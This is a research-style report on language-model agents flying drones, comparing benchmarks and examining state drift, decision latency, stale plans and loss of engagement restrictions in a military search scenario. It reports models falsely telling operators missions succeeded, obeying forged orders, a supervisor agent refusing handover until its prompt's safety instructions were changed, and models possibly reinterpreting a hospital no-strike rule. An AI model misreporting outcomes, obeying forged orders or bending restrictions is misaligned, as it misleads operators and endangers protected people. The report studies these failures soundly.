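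Other runs came close but did not fulfil the order. GPT-5.4's average progress was 45%, but it succeeded in only one mission in fifty. To pass an inspection mission, the drone has to finish within 5 metres of the spot a human pilot chose and face within 15 degrees of the same direction, so a drone that covers most of the distance but hovers 10 metres away fails.

### Three drones in the air

Neither benchmark requires a model to coordinate several real aircraft. Ludwig, Tuohy and Finnigan, in *Collaborative LLM-Based Agents for Autonomous Multi-UAV Mission Execution*, tried this with COLA, a prototype funded by the US Air Force. One agent supervised the search and three others each managed one drone. All four used OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The supervisor read a search plan prepared by a person, divided its waypoints among the drones and reassigned them when necessary. In simulation,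 the supervisor handled early battery failures and other problems that its instructions did not cover.

Four live flights went less smoothly. In each one, human pilots launched the three aircraft and then tried to hand control to the agents. On the second flight the supervisor refused, reporting that safety conditions were not met. Ludwig and colleagues suspected a discrepancy in the reported altitude and changed the code, but the supervisor refused again on the third flight. They then changed the safety instructions in the supervisor's prompt, and the fourth flight went as intended. During that flight, the agents also carried out an unplanned order from the operator to bring one drone home early and give its waypoints to another.

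Ludwig and colleagues also count the first flight as a success, except that wind made one aircraft miss its last waypoint. Reaching that waypoint was supposed to trigger its return, so someone had to bring it home by manual override. Their definition of success requires every aircraft to begin its return without a pilot's help, so by a strict reading only one of the four flights succeeded. Four flights are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that extensive simulation had missed faults that appeared almost immediately in the air.

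### Why the scores differ so widely

The three tests ask for quite different things:

| | DroneServer | MissionBench | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model starts with | Distances, directions and heights | A target to find or a route to follow by sight | A finished search plan |
| What it learns during the flight | Telemetry in numbers | Camera pictures | Telemetry and messages from other agents |
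| What counts as success | Mostly, reaching the required places and heights, within 20 metres | A correct report, a precise viewpoint or a route flown closely enough | Handover, search and return without a pilot's help |
| Result | 60% to 100% on ordinary missions | 34.8% at best | One flight of four in full, one more with an override |

Gemini 3.1 Pro provides the best comparison because it was tested on both benchmarks, though DroneServer used a preview version. It passed at least 90% of DroneServer's ordinary missions on both autopilots and about 35% of MissionBench's missions. The model was nearly the same, so most of the difference must come from the tests. DroneServer gives its orders in numbers, so the model needs almost no perception. Flying 60 metres north doesn't require recognising a street or a burning ship from above, and the autopilot works out where the drone is. DroneServer's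 scoring is also looser, so a drone can stop 20 metres short on a 60-metre flight and still pass.

The length of the chain cannot explain MissionBench's low scores. Most missions allow only 20 steps, and a single step can cover a quarter of the distance from start to finish. Gemini 3.1 Pro used about nine steps on such a mission. If errors came at a constant rate, a 35% success rate over nine steps would mean an 11% chance of a fatal error at each step. The same calculation gives roughly 0.3% per call for a model that passes 90% of its DroneServer missions. Neither benchmark scored individual steps, so these are not measured error rates, but they show how much the risk of error depends on what a step involves. In the hospital search described earlier, sending a drone to the start of its lane resembles a DroneServer task, while deciding whether a shape on the camera feed is the search target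 resembles a MissionBench task.

These scores may also become outdated quickly. Gemini Robotics 1.5 completed none of MissionBench's missions, but version 1.6 was among the best. Navaratnarajah and colleagues also found that larger models generally did better. The Claude models they tested, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, are older than most of those in DroneServer. DroneServer doesn't include Claude Fable 5, which Ramos-Silva and Burke used to write much of the software, or models released since their trials, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models might close much of the gap in perception, but we can't tell from these studies whether they do.

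### Where failures begin and whether they carry forward

An agent can misread its instructions, make a bad plan, issue a wrong command, misread a result or wrongly decide the task is done. Some of these mistakes harm only the step where they occur, while others also harm later ones.

Misreading the order can spoil the whole mission, because the agent then measures its progress against the wrong goal. For example, it may fly without error but search the wrong field. These tests contain few clear examples of misreading, since the orders in DroneServer included explicit distances and COLA started from a finished plan. The closest examples are the 13 trials in which a model obeyed a forged order. An agent can recover from a misreading if it rereads the order, but events in flight are unlikely to prompt it to do so.

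A bad plan can go unnoticed for many steps. In one hospital trial, GLM-4.7-flash reached the hospital, then drew and activated a geofence around it. This did no harm until the drone needed to leave, when DroneServer refused every command that would have brought it home and the model had to abandon the mission. COLA's first flight had a similar weakness, although the wind and the design were to blame rather than the model. The return depended on reaching the last waypoint, so one missed waypoint was enough to prevent it.

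A wrong command affects later steps only if the software accepts it. Only four of the 14,769 tool calls on ArduPilot named a tool that did not exist, and DroneServer's test program rejected them before they reached the drone. A correctly formed command with a wrong number is more dangerous. Ramos-Silva and Burke made this mistake five times in their own code, where confusion over which height counted as zero turned "20 metres above home" into a command to fly underground.

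When the software rejects a command, the model at least gets an error message it can respond to. The models still completed 69% of the ordinary ArduPilot missions in which at least one call failed or was refused, and 53% of such missions on PX4. Four configurations recovered every time on ArduPilot, while Grok 4.20 never did, with or without reasoning.

The harm from a misread result depends on the next command. In the 20 trials where a model treated "accepted" as "arrived", the drone turned back before finishing its outward leg, which was a failure but not dangerous. While developing DroneServer, Ramos-Silva and Burke saw the same mistake cause a crash in simulation. A model sent a takeoff command and immediately followed it with a command to fly to a destination, and the drone hit an obstacle because it had not climbed high enough. A fresh position reading would have exposed the mistake,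 but the model has to request one. Sometimes the reading itself is wrong, as may have happened when COLA's supervisor twice refused to take control.

The cause of the aimless flights in MissionBench is harder to identify. A model that flies away from the burning ship may have misread the image, or it may have detected the ship but misjudged the distance, and the scores do not distinguish between these errors.

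When a model wrongly decides that its task is done, the run ends, so no later steps remain in which the mistake could cause further errors or be corrected. But anyone who relies on the model's report may then act on the mistake. In half of DroneServer's failed trials, the model reported to the operator that the mission had succeeded. If a model in the hospital search wrongly reported that a lane had been searched, the other drones would have no reason to search it again.

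## When the agent's picture of the situation drifts from the truth

A drone can fly exactly where the model sends it and still end up in the wrong place if the model is wrong about where the target is or which lanes the drones have searched. An agent's state estimate is what it currently believes about its vehicles and surroundings. A language model usually has no separate place to store this estimate, so it is scattered through the context in telemetry, descriptions of camera images and sentences the model wrote earlier.

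### Wrong readings, old readings and false conclusions

A state estimate can be wrong because a sensor reading was false when it arrived. In Ramos-Silva and Burke's flights of real drones, nearby electronics heated one drone's barometer, which measures height by air pressure. The propellers cooled the barometer at takeoff, and the drone registered a climb that had not happened. The autopilot lowered the drone to compensate, while every altitude display held steady. A model that accurately reported the displayed height would still have been wrong about the drone's actual height.

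A correct reading can also go out of date. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang and colleagues describe a simulated robot whose gripper randomly dropped a block. The agent did not look again and went on acting as if nothing had changed.

The model may also draw a false conclusion and later read it as fact. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent whose command failed for lack of permission, but which assumed the command had worked and issued others that depended on it. In one of DroneServer's tests, the drone should have landed at its launch point, but the model reported that the mission was complete in the same message that gave the drone's position as 1,209 metres away.

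These faults need different fixes. Another reading would have helped the robot with the dropped block. The warm barometer would have repeated its error on a second reading, so a different sensor is needed to expose it. The model that was 1,209 metres from home already had a correct reading and needed to check its conclusion against it.

### What a Kalman filter does with an old sighting

Conventional tracking software deals with ageing observations by means of a Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating something's position from noisy measurements. *Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* (2026) gives its two equations:

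xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + wₜ

yₜ = Hₜ xₜ + vₜ

A Kalman filter tracks a target using two equations. The first describes how the target's state x (its position and speed, for instance) follows from its state a moment earlier, plus a random disturbance w, such as a driver braking. The second describes a measurement y as that state plus a random error v. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) explains that if the errors follow a bell curve, the filter needs to store only a best estimate and its covariance, which describes how far off the estimate may be. The filter updates both together. Between measurements, only the first equation applies, and the uncertainty grows.

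Suppose the search target in the hospital mission is a truck. A drone sees it on a straight road 840 metres east of the launch point, driving east at 5 metres per second, then loses it behind a building. The standard deviation, a typical size for the error, is 10 metres for the position and 2 metres per second for the speed. After t seconds, the filter predicts that the truck is 840 + 5t metres east of the launch point, with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 10² + (2t)².

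| Seconds since the sighting | Filter's predicted position | Standard deviation | Line in the model's context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 840 m | 10 m | "Truck 840 m east, driving east" |
| 10 | 890 m | 22 m | "Truck 840 m east, driving east" |
| 30 | 990 m | 61 m | "Truck 840 m east, driving east" |
| 60 | 1,140 m | 120 m | "Truck 840 m east, driving east" |

The example assumes that the truck keeps a constant speed. If it might brake or turn, the uncertainty would grow faster.

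When the drone sees the truck again, the filter moves its estimate from the prediction toward the new sighting by a fraction P/(P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the sighting. If the truck has been out of view for two seconds, the fraction is 0.54, so the prediction and the sighting count about equally. After a minute it is 0.99, and the filter practically discards its prediction.

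A line of text recording a truck's position stays the same until a later step replaces it, even as the sighting gets older. The model may well reason that the truck has moved, but it needs to know how old the sighting is, and DroneServer's telemetry had no timestamps. The model could also write that the position is uncertain, but that sentence would stay the same too until a later step replaced it.

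A Kalman filter can also be wrong. Another of Ramos-Silva and Burke's drones estimated its height with an extended Kalman filter, a version for more complicated motion. The estimate drifted while the drone waited on the ground, and the error persisted in flight. A filter also tracks only the quantities its designers included. One that tracks a truck's position can't record that a drone has searched half a lane, or a guess that the truck is heading to the hospital. An orchestrator needs that kind of information too, and may have to keep it in text.

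### How well models keep track of changes

Current models can keep track of changing facts, at least in simple settings. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could do so on three well-defined tasks, especially when they reasoned step by step. Older models began well but often failed after a certain number of steps.

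Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined what happens inside language models as they read about objects that someone adds, moves and removes. The models collected the relevant information all at once, when the question became clear, rather than updating a picture of the world with each change as a filter does. To remove an object, they relied on a fragile internal tag that suppresses it globally, and the team used this shortcut to predict mistakes that the models then made. If larger agents work in the same way, an agent supervising three drones reconstructs the situation at each step from a text that still contains every outdated line.

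Outdated information in the context causes errors even when the current fact is also there. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, call this state drift. They built 234 long conversations about research projects, shopping and personal finance in which facts change, along with other facts that depend on them. For example, if a project needs fewer annotators, it may also need fewer from outside. Each question has a current answer and an outdated one, so the scoring shows whether the model used old information or made a different error. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best existing method gave the current answer only 20.5% of the time. When the model was given the whole conversation, the figure was 14.9%.

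These scores exaggerate how often drift happens in ordinary use. Fan and colleagues designed the conversations to catch simple strategies, such as trusting whichever value appears most often, and they switched the models' reasoning off. They also gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash an existing memory test with all the necessary facts in the prompt, and it got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Two other language models both classified 16 of those errors, about 5% of all the questions, as drift. Human annotators generally classified fewer errors as drift than the models did. Turning reasoning on did not help in a sample of 50 questions. Accuracy fell from 84% to 76%, a difference that could be chance.

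Embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated space, sometimes fail to revise a false belief when they see evidence against it. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) examined 100 such cases in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The researchers probed the agent's beliefs before an action, after the action, and after it had received the result. Once it had acted, the agent was strongly committed to a false belief, and the new observation weakened that belief slightly but did not overturn it. The researchers collected only cases in which the agent had ignored an observation, so the result does not show how common the fault is.

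*Theory of Space* (2026) tested how well agents update their map of a space when it changes. Agents explored a space, the experimenters moved or rotated some objects, and the agents explored again. Their revised maps remained biased towards the old layout. The bias was much worse in agents that worked from images than in those that worked from text, especially for the direction an object faced. An orchestrator that relies on drone cameras may therefore be more prone to this bias than one that reads only telemetry.

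### Trucks that move, disappear and turn up twice

There is no known public test of language models tracking vehicles on a battlefield, so we can only infer how these experiments apply there. The battlefield is probably harder in one respect, because a truck can drive away without anyone reporting it, while in Fan and colleagues' conversations someone always states that a fact has changed.

A lost contact is the clearest case. No new observation contradicts the old one, so an agent could send a drone to the 840-metre mark long after the truck has left. It could also make the opposite mistake by dropping the truck from its plans too early. Fan and colleagues included conversations in which the old answer is still right and a model fails by abandoning it.

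Duplicate sightings are hard to recognise without a measure of uncertainty. Suppose two drones report trucks 100 metres apart at the same moment, each accurate to 10 metres. The typical error in the distance between them is 14 metres, so there are almost certainly two trucks. Suppose instead that one drone lost the truck a minute ago, and another sees a truck 100 metres from where the filter predicts the first to be. The prediction has a standard deviation of 120 metres, so this could easily be the same truck. A model given only the two positions can't distinguish these cases. It may count one truck twice and send a drone after one that isn't there, or merge two trucks and leave one unwatched. *How Far Are We?* (2026), which sets out the subtasks of a tracking problem, requires an uncertainty for every position because matching later sightings to targets depends on it.

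When reports conflict, a model may favour the one it has read most often. For example, four old reports that a truck is at the gate might outweigh one new report that it is in the yard, particularly if the model repeated the old position in its own notes. Fan and colleagues test for this error separately from the use of outdated facts. Reports from another agent may also include that agent's own mistakes.

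Even when the agent has every position right, it may lose track of which truck it was following. Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Binding Drift in Multi-Step Tool-Augmented Agents*, studied the equivalent problem in simulated office work. For example, an agent had to pick out a customer account from others with similar names, then act on it over several steps. Across eight models, the agent started with the right item but later acted on a different one in 18% of eligible runs. In runs with at least three scored actions, the rate of wrong items rose from 3% in the first two actions to 28% in the third. An agent told to follow "the truck" seems open to the same error when several similar trucks are in view.

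### A long flight with the record on the server

One way to protect a state estimate is to keep it outside the model. DroneServer can do this for a long flight. A single tool call sends the server a list of waypoints. The server loads them into the autopilot and returns a mission ID within a second. While the autopilot flies the route, the server saves the drone's progress to disk, and it orders a return when the battery falls to 25% or a landing at 10%. Whoever ordered the flight can ask the server for the flight's status instead of having to remember it.

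Ramos-Silva and Burke tested this in simulation on a survey of 16 waypoints and about 4.8 kilometres. During the flight they shut down the client, the program that had ordered it, and left the server without one for four minutes. The drone completed all 19 items in its flight plan in 37.8 minutes, and a repeat took 37.7 minutes. They consider a shorter flight of 10.7 minutes better evidence because they recorded it in far more detail. In that flight the drone reached four more items while no client was connected, and a new client then rejoined the same mission. The client was a script each time, with no language model involved.

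Language models did much worse when they supervised the same class of mission, passing only three of the nine long trials mentioned earlier. In each trial, a different model had to fly a simulated survey of 16 waypoints and monitor it to the end. One of the three passed only because Ramos-Silva and Burke had raised the limit on the number of turns after flights had begun.

They call this contrast the clearest architectural result of their study and conclude that the component that holds the mission's state must also report the mission's status. They do not see a better model or prompt as the remedy for fragile long flights.

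The comparison is too small and too uneven to establish this. If the two arrangements were equally reliable and six of these twelve flights were bound to succeed, all three of the server-held flights would still be among the successes about one time in eleven. The arrangements also differ in more than where the record is kept, because the script gave one order while the models had to make decisions throughout. A fair test would have the same models fly the same survey several times, with and without a record on the server. Three of the nine models passed, so the results don't rule out that a better model would help.

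The study's failure reports support the conclusion better. In 30 of the 62 failed trials that models reported as successes, the model repeated a false message that DroneServer had generated. In 18 other failures, the error was plainly visible, and no model claimed success. Models evidently rely heavily on the status they receive, so it should come from the component that has the facts. But some of the false messages came from the software that managed missions, so holding the record did not guarantee accuracy. The advantage of such software is that programmers can test it without a model and correct it.

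While the server manages a mission, no model revises the plan, so if a truck appears halfway through, the drone can respond only by following a few fixed safety rules. Ramos-Silva and Burke suggest a program that keeps the record and consults the model only when a decision is needed, but they have not tested one.

### When the stored record is false

Other researchers have built stores for agents that do keep making decisions. Fan and colleagues' StateMem uses a language model to turn each message into short entries and note which entries depend on others. When one entry changes, conventional code marks its dependants for rechecking. If the truck's position changed, for instance, the code would flag the search area the agent had derived from it. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, StateMem raised the share of up-to-date answers from 20.5% to 36.3%, a large improvement, though most answers were still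 wrong.

Misleading text in an agent's context can cause errors even when a correct record is also present. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) tested agents whose users revised their requests partway through a task. Giving the agents an explicit record of the current request recovered some of the lost performance. Some errors remained even when the experimenters supplied the exact state, with the earlier dialogue still in the context. An orchestrator would probably need to remove outdated reports from the model's context as well as add current ones.

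The greater danger is a false entry. Suresh Babu and Indukuri tried a simple store that saves the first item the agent identifies and uses it at every later step. This eliminated the drift from right items to wrong ones. They then planted a wrong item at the start of 1,280 runs. Without the store, the agents often returned to the right item by themselves and took 907 wrong actions. With it, they took 2,746, and no run succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5's wrong actions rose from 52 to 442. In the hospital search, a store like this would keep every drone on the first truck the model picked out, even if it was the wrong one.

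When a small second model reread the original instruction before each action, wrong actions fell to 189. However, unnecessary requests for clarification rose from 743 to 2,056, and slightly fewer runs succeeded than with no protection. An operator could answer some of those requests, but not while the link is down. Rereading also helps only with facts that the instruction contains. It could show that the agent is following the wrong kind of vehicle, but not that the second drone has stopped halfway along its lane.

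Facts of that kind have to be checked against the world. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), one agent keeps the record, another does the work, and a third inspects the result but cannot change it. The record counts a task as complete only when the inspection supports it. The system raised the share of tasks that Qwen 3.7-Plus completed from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a test of computer work, and from 2.8% to 8.3% on OSWorld 2.0, a harder test. The system also divides the work into smaller tasks and starts each with a fresh context, so the verified record may account for only part of the gain.

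Inspection is also much easier on a computer, where a program can reopen a file with little effort, than in the field, where a drone has to fly back over a lane. Some of the hospital mission's state is still easy to verify. Conventional software could compare the second drone's recorded path with the boundaries of its lane, and reject an entry that marks the lane as finished when the path covers only half of it. The software could also write positions and battery charges directly into the store, each with its time, and label anything the model adds as an inference. Identifying the truck would still depend on a model's interpretation of a camera image, and models did poorly on MissionBench's camera-guided missions.

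## Slow decisions and stale plans

An orchestrator's record can be accurate when the model reads it and out of date by the time the drone acts on the model's decision. The model takes seconds to decide, and meanwhile the drone keeps flying and the truck keeps driving. The drone may then carry out a stale plan, one that no longer suits the situation.

### How often each layer has to act

A drone's control system works in layers, and the lower layers have to act far more often than the higher ones. The lowest layer adjusts the motors to keep the drone level. It runs on board hundreds of times a second, according to Ramos Silva and Burke, and needs neither a language model nor a radio link. Slower loops in the autopilot hold the drone's position and follow its route.

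Vision-language-action models, the kind that Fury reportedly uses, typically take tens to hundreds of milliseconds for one run, according to *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports 80 milliseconds on a powerful desktop graphics card. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports 150 milliseconds for the π0.5 model and 206 for the smaller SmolVLA. Developers built these models mainly for robot arms, so the times are only a rough guide to drones.

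The language models that flew DroneServer's missions were slower again. For the eleven main configurations, the median decision took between 0.65 and 3.05 seconds.

| Layer | Time per decision | Distance flown at 12 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Motor stabilisation | Under 0.01 s | About 10 cm or less |
| Vision-language-action model | 0.08 to 0.2 s | 1 to 2.5 m |
| Language model at a provider's data centre | 0.65 to 3 s | 8 to 37 m |
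| Small language model on a laptop | 14.5 to 35 s | 170 to 420 m |

A model that takes seconds per decision can choose a search lane or send a drone home, but it can't keep the drone level or dodge a crane. It is too slow even for some simple jobs. After landing, a drone should disarm (disable its motors). On every real flight that Ramos Silva and Burke could check against the drone's own log, the autopilot had disarmed the drone 1.3 to 5 seconds before the model's command arrived.

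### Where the time goes

Inference is usually the longest part of the delay, but the delay starts with sensing. A position request took about 0.13 seconds on one of DroneServer's real drones and 1.13 seconds on another, which ran a different autopilot. Transmission between the test program and DroneServer added about 7 milliseconds, though a jammed or distant radio link could add far more. Executing a model's tool call took about 0.2 seconds with simulated ArduPilot and 0.37 with PX4. DroneServer's safety checks accounted for 0.12 milliseconds of that, so removing them would save almost no time.

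The vehicle also takes time to respond. A drone flying at 12 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared takes three seconds and 18 metres to stop.

In the hospital search, the delays would total five seconds: 1.1 seconds for a slow position reading, 3 for inference, 0.4 for a tool call and 0.5 before the drone starts to turn. The drone travels 60 metres in that time. If the position reading puts the hospital boundary 50 metres ahead and the model commands a turn, the drone crosses the boundary before it starts to turn.

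The operator could slow the drone to 3 metres per second. It would then travel only 15 metres in five seconds, but the search would take four times as long. A drone with rotors can also hover while the model decides, although this uses battery charge. Most fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. Whether the drone slows down or hovers, the truck can keep moving while the model decides.

### The chance that a plan is out of date

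If changes relevant to a plan arrive independently at an average rate r, the probability that the plan is out of date after a delay t is 1 − exp(−rt). With one change a minute, this probability is 15% for a ten-second delay and 3% for a two-second delay. Over the 60 decisions in the hospital search, the ten-second model would act on outdated information about nine times, and the two-second model about twice.

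The delay t runs from the observation to the end of the action, so it includes the time the drone spends carrying out the plan. If a plan takes five minutes to fly, there is a 99% chance that something relevant will change before the drone finishes.

The formula gives the probability of a change, but not every change causes harm. If the truck moves ten metres while a drone is flying toward it, the drone may still find the truck. Changes also tend to come in bursts, for example when a driver notices the drone and speeds away. At the same average rate of change, bursts affect fewer decisions than the formula predicts, but they affect several in a row.

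### Asked to hold for ten seconds

Language models keep time poorly, as DroneServer's hover mission shows. The mission includes an unscored hold of about ten seconds. Ramos Silva and Burke timed this hold separately in all 110 simulated flights, from the end of the takeoff call to the model's next flight command.

The median hold was 8.3 seconds, close to the requested time, but individual flights ranged from 1.1 to 26.7 seconds, with the middle half between 3.4 and 12.8. Only 26 flights (24%) came within two seconds of the request. Hold times varied much more by model than by autopilot. The median was 1.9 seconds for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 18.1 seconds for Claude Opus 5, while the medians for ArduPilot and PX4 were 0.2 seconds apart.

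The models had no clock, and DroneServer gave them no command that waits for a set time. A model could let time pass only by making another tool call, such as a request for the drone's position. The hold therefore lasted roughly the number of calls multiplied by the time each one took. In nine cases, the model announced a ten-second wait and issued the command that ended it in the same message.

The nine real hover flights went no better, and none came within two seconds of the requested time. In four, the order simply asked for ten seconds, and the drone hovered for 2.6 to 5.1 seconds. In the other five, the prompt told the model to keep reading telemetry until the time had actually passed, and the drone hovered too long in every flight, once for 41.3 seconds instead of five.

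In an audit of the real flights, the models met 19 of 36 timing demands, stopped too early in 6 and ran too long in 11. They succeeded in all five cases where the prompt set a minimum time and required the model to keep polling, but failed in both cases where the prompt set a deadline. A single decision and tool call together took at least 1.9 seconds on the ArduPilot drone and 4.6 seconds on the PX4 drone, longer than the deadlines allowed.

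In a separate flight, DeepSeek v4-pro, a model that reasons at length before acting, chose the correct move too late. Overheating had left its drone with little time in the air, and the drone had sunk to the ground by itself about 0.7 seconds earlier. DroneServer rejected the command.

### More reasoning or a faster answer

Longer reasoning can make a decision more accurate, but it also delays the decision. Suppose the model has a probability e of choosing wrongly given what it has read, and takes time t to decide. If relevant changes occur at random at an average rate r, and every one makes the plan wrong, the probability that the decision is both right and current is (1 − e) × exp(−rt).

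Suppose a model makes the wrong decision 5% of the time when it takes one second and 1% of the time when it takes ten. If the situation changes once a minute on average, the fast decision is both correct and still current 93% of the time, and the slow one 84%. If it changes once an hour, the rates are 95% and 99%. The two settings do equally well when the situation changes about every 3.6 minutes. A developer who tests the model on a situation that doesn't change would always choose the slow setting, even for missions in which it does worse.

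Experiments with games show the same trade-off. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, built 100 small visual games, such as entering a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. They could run each game live, slow it down or pause it while the model decided. GPT-6 Astra passed the following share at a low and a very high reasoning setting:

| Game speed | Low reasoning | Very high reasoning |
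|---|---|---|
| Live | 8% | 9% |
| 64 times slower | 42% | 57% |
| Paused for each decision | 58% | 75% |

Extra reasoning improved Astra's results considerably when the game waited and hardly at all when it did not.

In some cases, higher reasoning effort made models less successful in live play. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 50 games and web tasks, and the best success rate in live play was 44%. Six of the models were also tested with the clock paused, and higher reasoning effort helped all six in that setting. In live play, however, it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 16% to 8%.

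Part of that fall could come from slow servers, so Tang and colleagues also ran a version in which every token a model generated took the same amount of simulated time. More reasoning then lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate from 44% to 30% but raised Kimi K3's from 24% to 36%. A developer would have to find the best reasoning setting separately for each model and kind of mission.

These scores do not predict how often a drone mission would succeed. Many of the games demand a response within a second or so, whereas an agent choosing the next search lane may have half a minute, which is closer to the pace of the slowed games. Speed alone is also not enough for success. In Realtime-Bench, the model Jev 1.13 responded in under a second but succeeded in all three attempts on only 8% of tasks.

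### Faster models and longer action sequences

Running a small model on the drone avoids the radio link, but the model is fast only on suitable hardware. Ramos Silva and Burke cite an onboard system whose 14-billion-parameter model produced five or six tokens a second and drew up to 220 watts. At that rate, a 50-token tool call takes about nine seconds. The small models they ran on a laptop took 14.5 to 35 seconds per decision. *SmolVLA* (2025) describes the opposite arrangement for low-power robots, in which a remote server runs the model and sends back the actions, so the robot depends on the link again.

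Action chunking also saves time by having the model produce several actions in one inference. The robot does not have to wait for the model between those actions, and the model makes fewer separate decisions that could go wrong. However, the actions are all based on the same observation, which is older by the time the robot carries out the last one.

*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes a drone planner that uses a single call to a language model to produce the whole mission as a list of tool calls. Conventional software carries out the list in order and queries the model again only if a tool call fails, this time with a fresh description of the scene. Uysal and colleagues acknowledge that the design is brittle when a target moves or an obstacle appears during the mission. For example, if a target truck drives away without causing a tool call to fail, the drone still flies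 to the truck's old position.

### Planning while acting

A robot can also keep moving while the model plans its next actions, so the new plan is based on a situation that has since changed. With a delay of 150 milliseconds and an action every 50 milliseconds, the robot has carried out three more actions by the time the new plan arrives, and it can jerk or overshoot as it switches over.

Several methods reduce this mismatch. *VLASH* (2025) uses the commands already under way to calculate where the robot will be when the new actions begin, and gives the model that position instead of the old one. *FutureRTC* (2026) also predicts what the robot will observe. A drone can predict its own movement fairly well from its commands, but it can't use them to predict whether a truck driver is about to turn.

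*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) introduced real-time chunking, which smooths the transition between action sequences by fitting each new one to the end of the previous one. But *Same Path, Less Time* found that the method made π0.5's inference take 1.79 times as long, or about 270 milliseconds instead of 150.

Language models can divide the work in a similar way. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tested agents in three games that kept running while the model reasoned. An agent that reasoned at length before acting scored 0.92 out of 1 under the mildest time pressure and 0.05 under the harshest. In Snake, it followed an outdated plan into a wall. Wen and colleagues then ran two models at once. One planned at length, while the other chose each move using the unfinished plan and the latest state of the game.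 The pair's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58, but the agent needed computing power for two models.

Training under time pressure may work better. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on games that kept running while it reasoned. They added each new observation to its context as it reasoned, and gradually sped the games up. On familiar Snake tasks at the highest speed, the trained model earned 0.85 of the available reward, compared with 0.02 for the same model trained only on games that paused while it reasoned.

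New observations helped much less when the model had little time to use them. Adding them raised the reward from 0.56 to 0.94 at the lowest speed, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 at the highest. Schneider and colleagues tested only Snake and Frogger, in which the model can practise the same few moves thousands of times. A drone's supervisor would face far more varied situations.

### Expiry times and waits in code

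If a late command would be dangerous, the orchestrator can give it an expiry time. Each command would carry the time of the observation it was based on, and conventional software would reject the command once that observation was too old. With a limit of five seconds, and relevant changes coming once a minute, at most 8% of commands would be out of date when they started.

The limit also blocks commands that are still correct. A model that needs six seconds per decision could never act under a five-second limit. The vehicle therefore needs a fallback controller that does something safe, such as holding position, when no valid command arrives. Ramos Silva and Burke plan to add tools with deadlines to DroneServer but have not tested them.

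They also plan to timestamp every telemetry reading and add a proper wait command. In four simulated hovers, the model in effect tried this command by calling a tool that waits up to ten seconds for a message from the autopilot. Five of the six calls lasted almost exactly 10.01 seconds, but all four flights still held too long because the model's usual decision time was added to the wait. To hold for exactly ten seconds, the software would have to time the whole manoeuvre and start the landing itself.

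A model can use code for more than waiting. When Aggarwal and Welleck let GPT-6 Astra write programs during their live games, its pass rate rose from 9% to 31%. For the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that found each key in the picture and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. In the hospital search, a model could write a rule that turns a drone back whenever it comes within 80 metres of the boundary.

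This works only for events the model can foresee and software can reliably detect. Even with code, Astra's pass rate stayed far below the 75% it reached when the games paused. Wen and colleagues found that programs written by DeepSeek-R1 helped in Freeway, a simple road-crossing game, but did worse than moves the model chose directly in the other two games. A faulty script can also repeat its mistake several times a second, long before the model reads the result.

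## Losing engagement restrictions during a long mission

The order to keep the drones out of the hospital holds for the whole search, whereas a truck sighting can be out of date within seconds. The agent can still lose the order. In the invented mission, the operator states it at step 1, and no drone has a reason to go near the hospital until step 48. The model must still have the order in its context at that point and apply it.

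### No-strike lists and restricted targets

An engagement restriction is an order that limits what a force may attack, or how. American doctrine records many of these restrictions in two lists, defined in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). A no-strike list names places, people and organisations that forces may not attack because their function is civilian or noncombatant. Its most sensitive category includes hospitals, schools, embassies and dams that would flood civilian areas if they broke. A restricted target list names valid military targets that forces may attack only within certain limits, such as a ban on a particular kind of weapon.

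A school becomes a lawful target if an enemy stores weapons in it, and a hospital in military use can lose its protection after a warning is ignored. Commanders decide whether a site has lost its protection. Forces must also check each target against the latest no-strike list before they attack. NATO (2016) calls for particular care with targets near a listed entity, although the United States rejected the legal reasoning in the relevant paragraph.

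In doctrine, the check comes just before the attack, but an operator who types a restriction into the opening order gives it at the start of the mission. Unless the orchestrator treats the restriction specially, it sits in the context among battery reports and camera descriptions, and any process that shortens the context can remove it.

### Four ways to lose a rule

Suppose the third drone runs low on battery at step 48, and the model sends the second drone to take over its lane. The direct route passes over the hospital. The model could choose this route for any of four reasons.

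The rule may no longer be in the context. When the text grows too long, an orchestrator can summarise or delete earlier parts, which is called context compaction. The agent then acts on the shortened text instead of the full history, as *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains. A summary such as "lanes 1 and 2 finished, drone 3 low on battery" is enough to continue the search but does not mention a hospital.

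The rule may still be there but have no effect, because the model neglects one sentence among thousands of words of later telemetry.

The model may also consider the rule but interpret it in a way that permits the direct route. It might read "Keep out of the hospital" as covering the building but not the air above it, which is convenient when a lane still has to be flown and batteries are draining.

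Finally, the model may understand the rule as the operator meant it but fail to notice that it applies. A tool call contains coordinates, so the model has to calculate whether the line between two points crosses the hospital grounds. The model might also fail to recognise the hospital on camera if it is a row of tents.

A model has forgotten a rule only if the rule was deleted or neglected. Repeating the rule can help in both cases, but it helps much less when the model has already read the rule and misinterpreted it, or has not connected it with the route.

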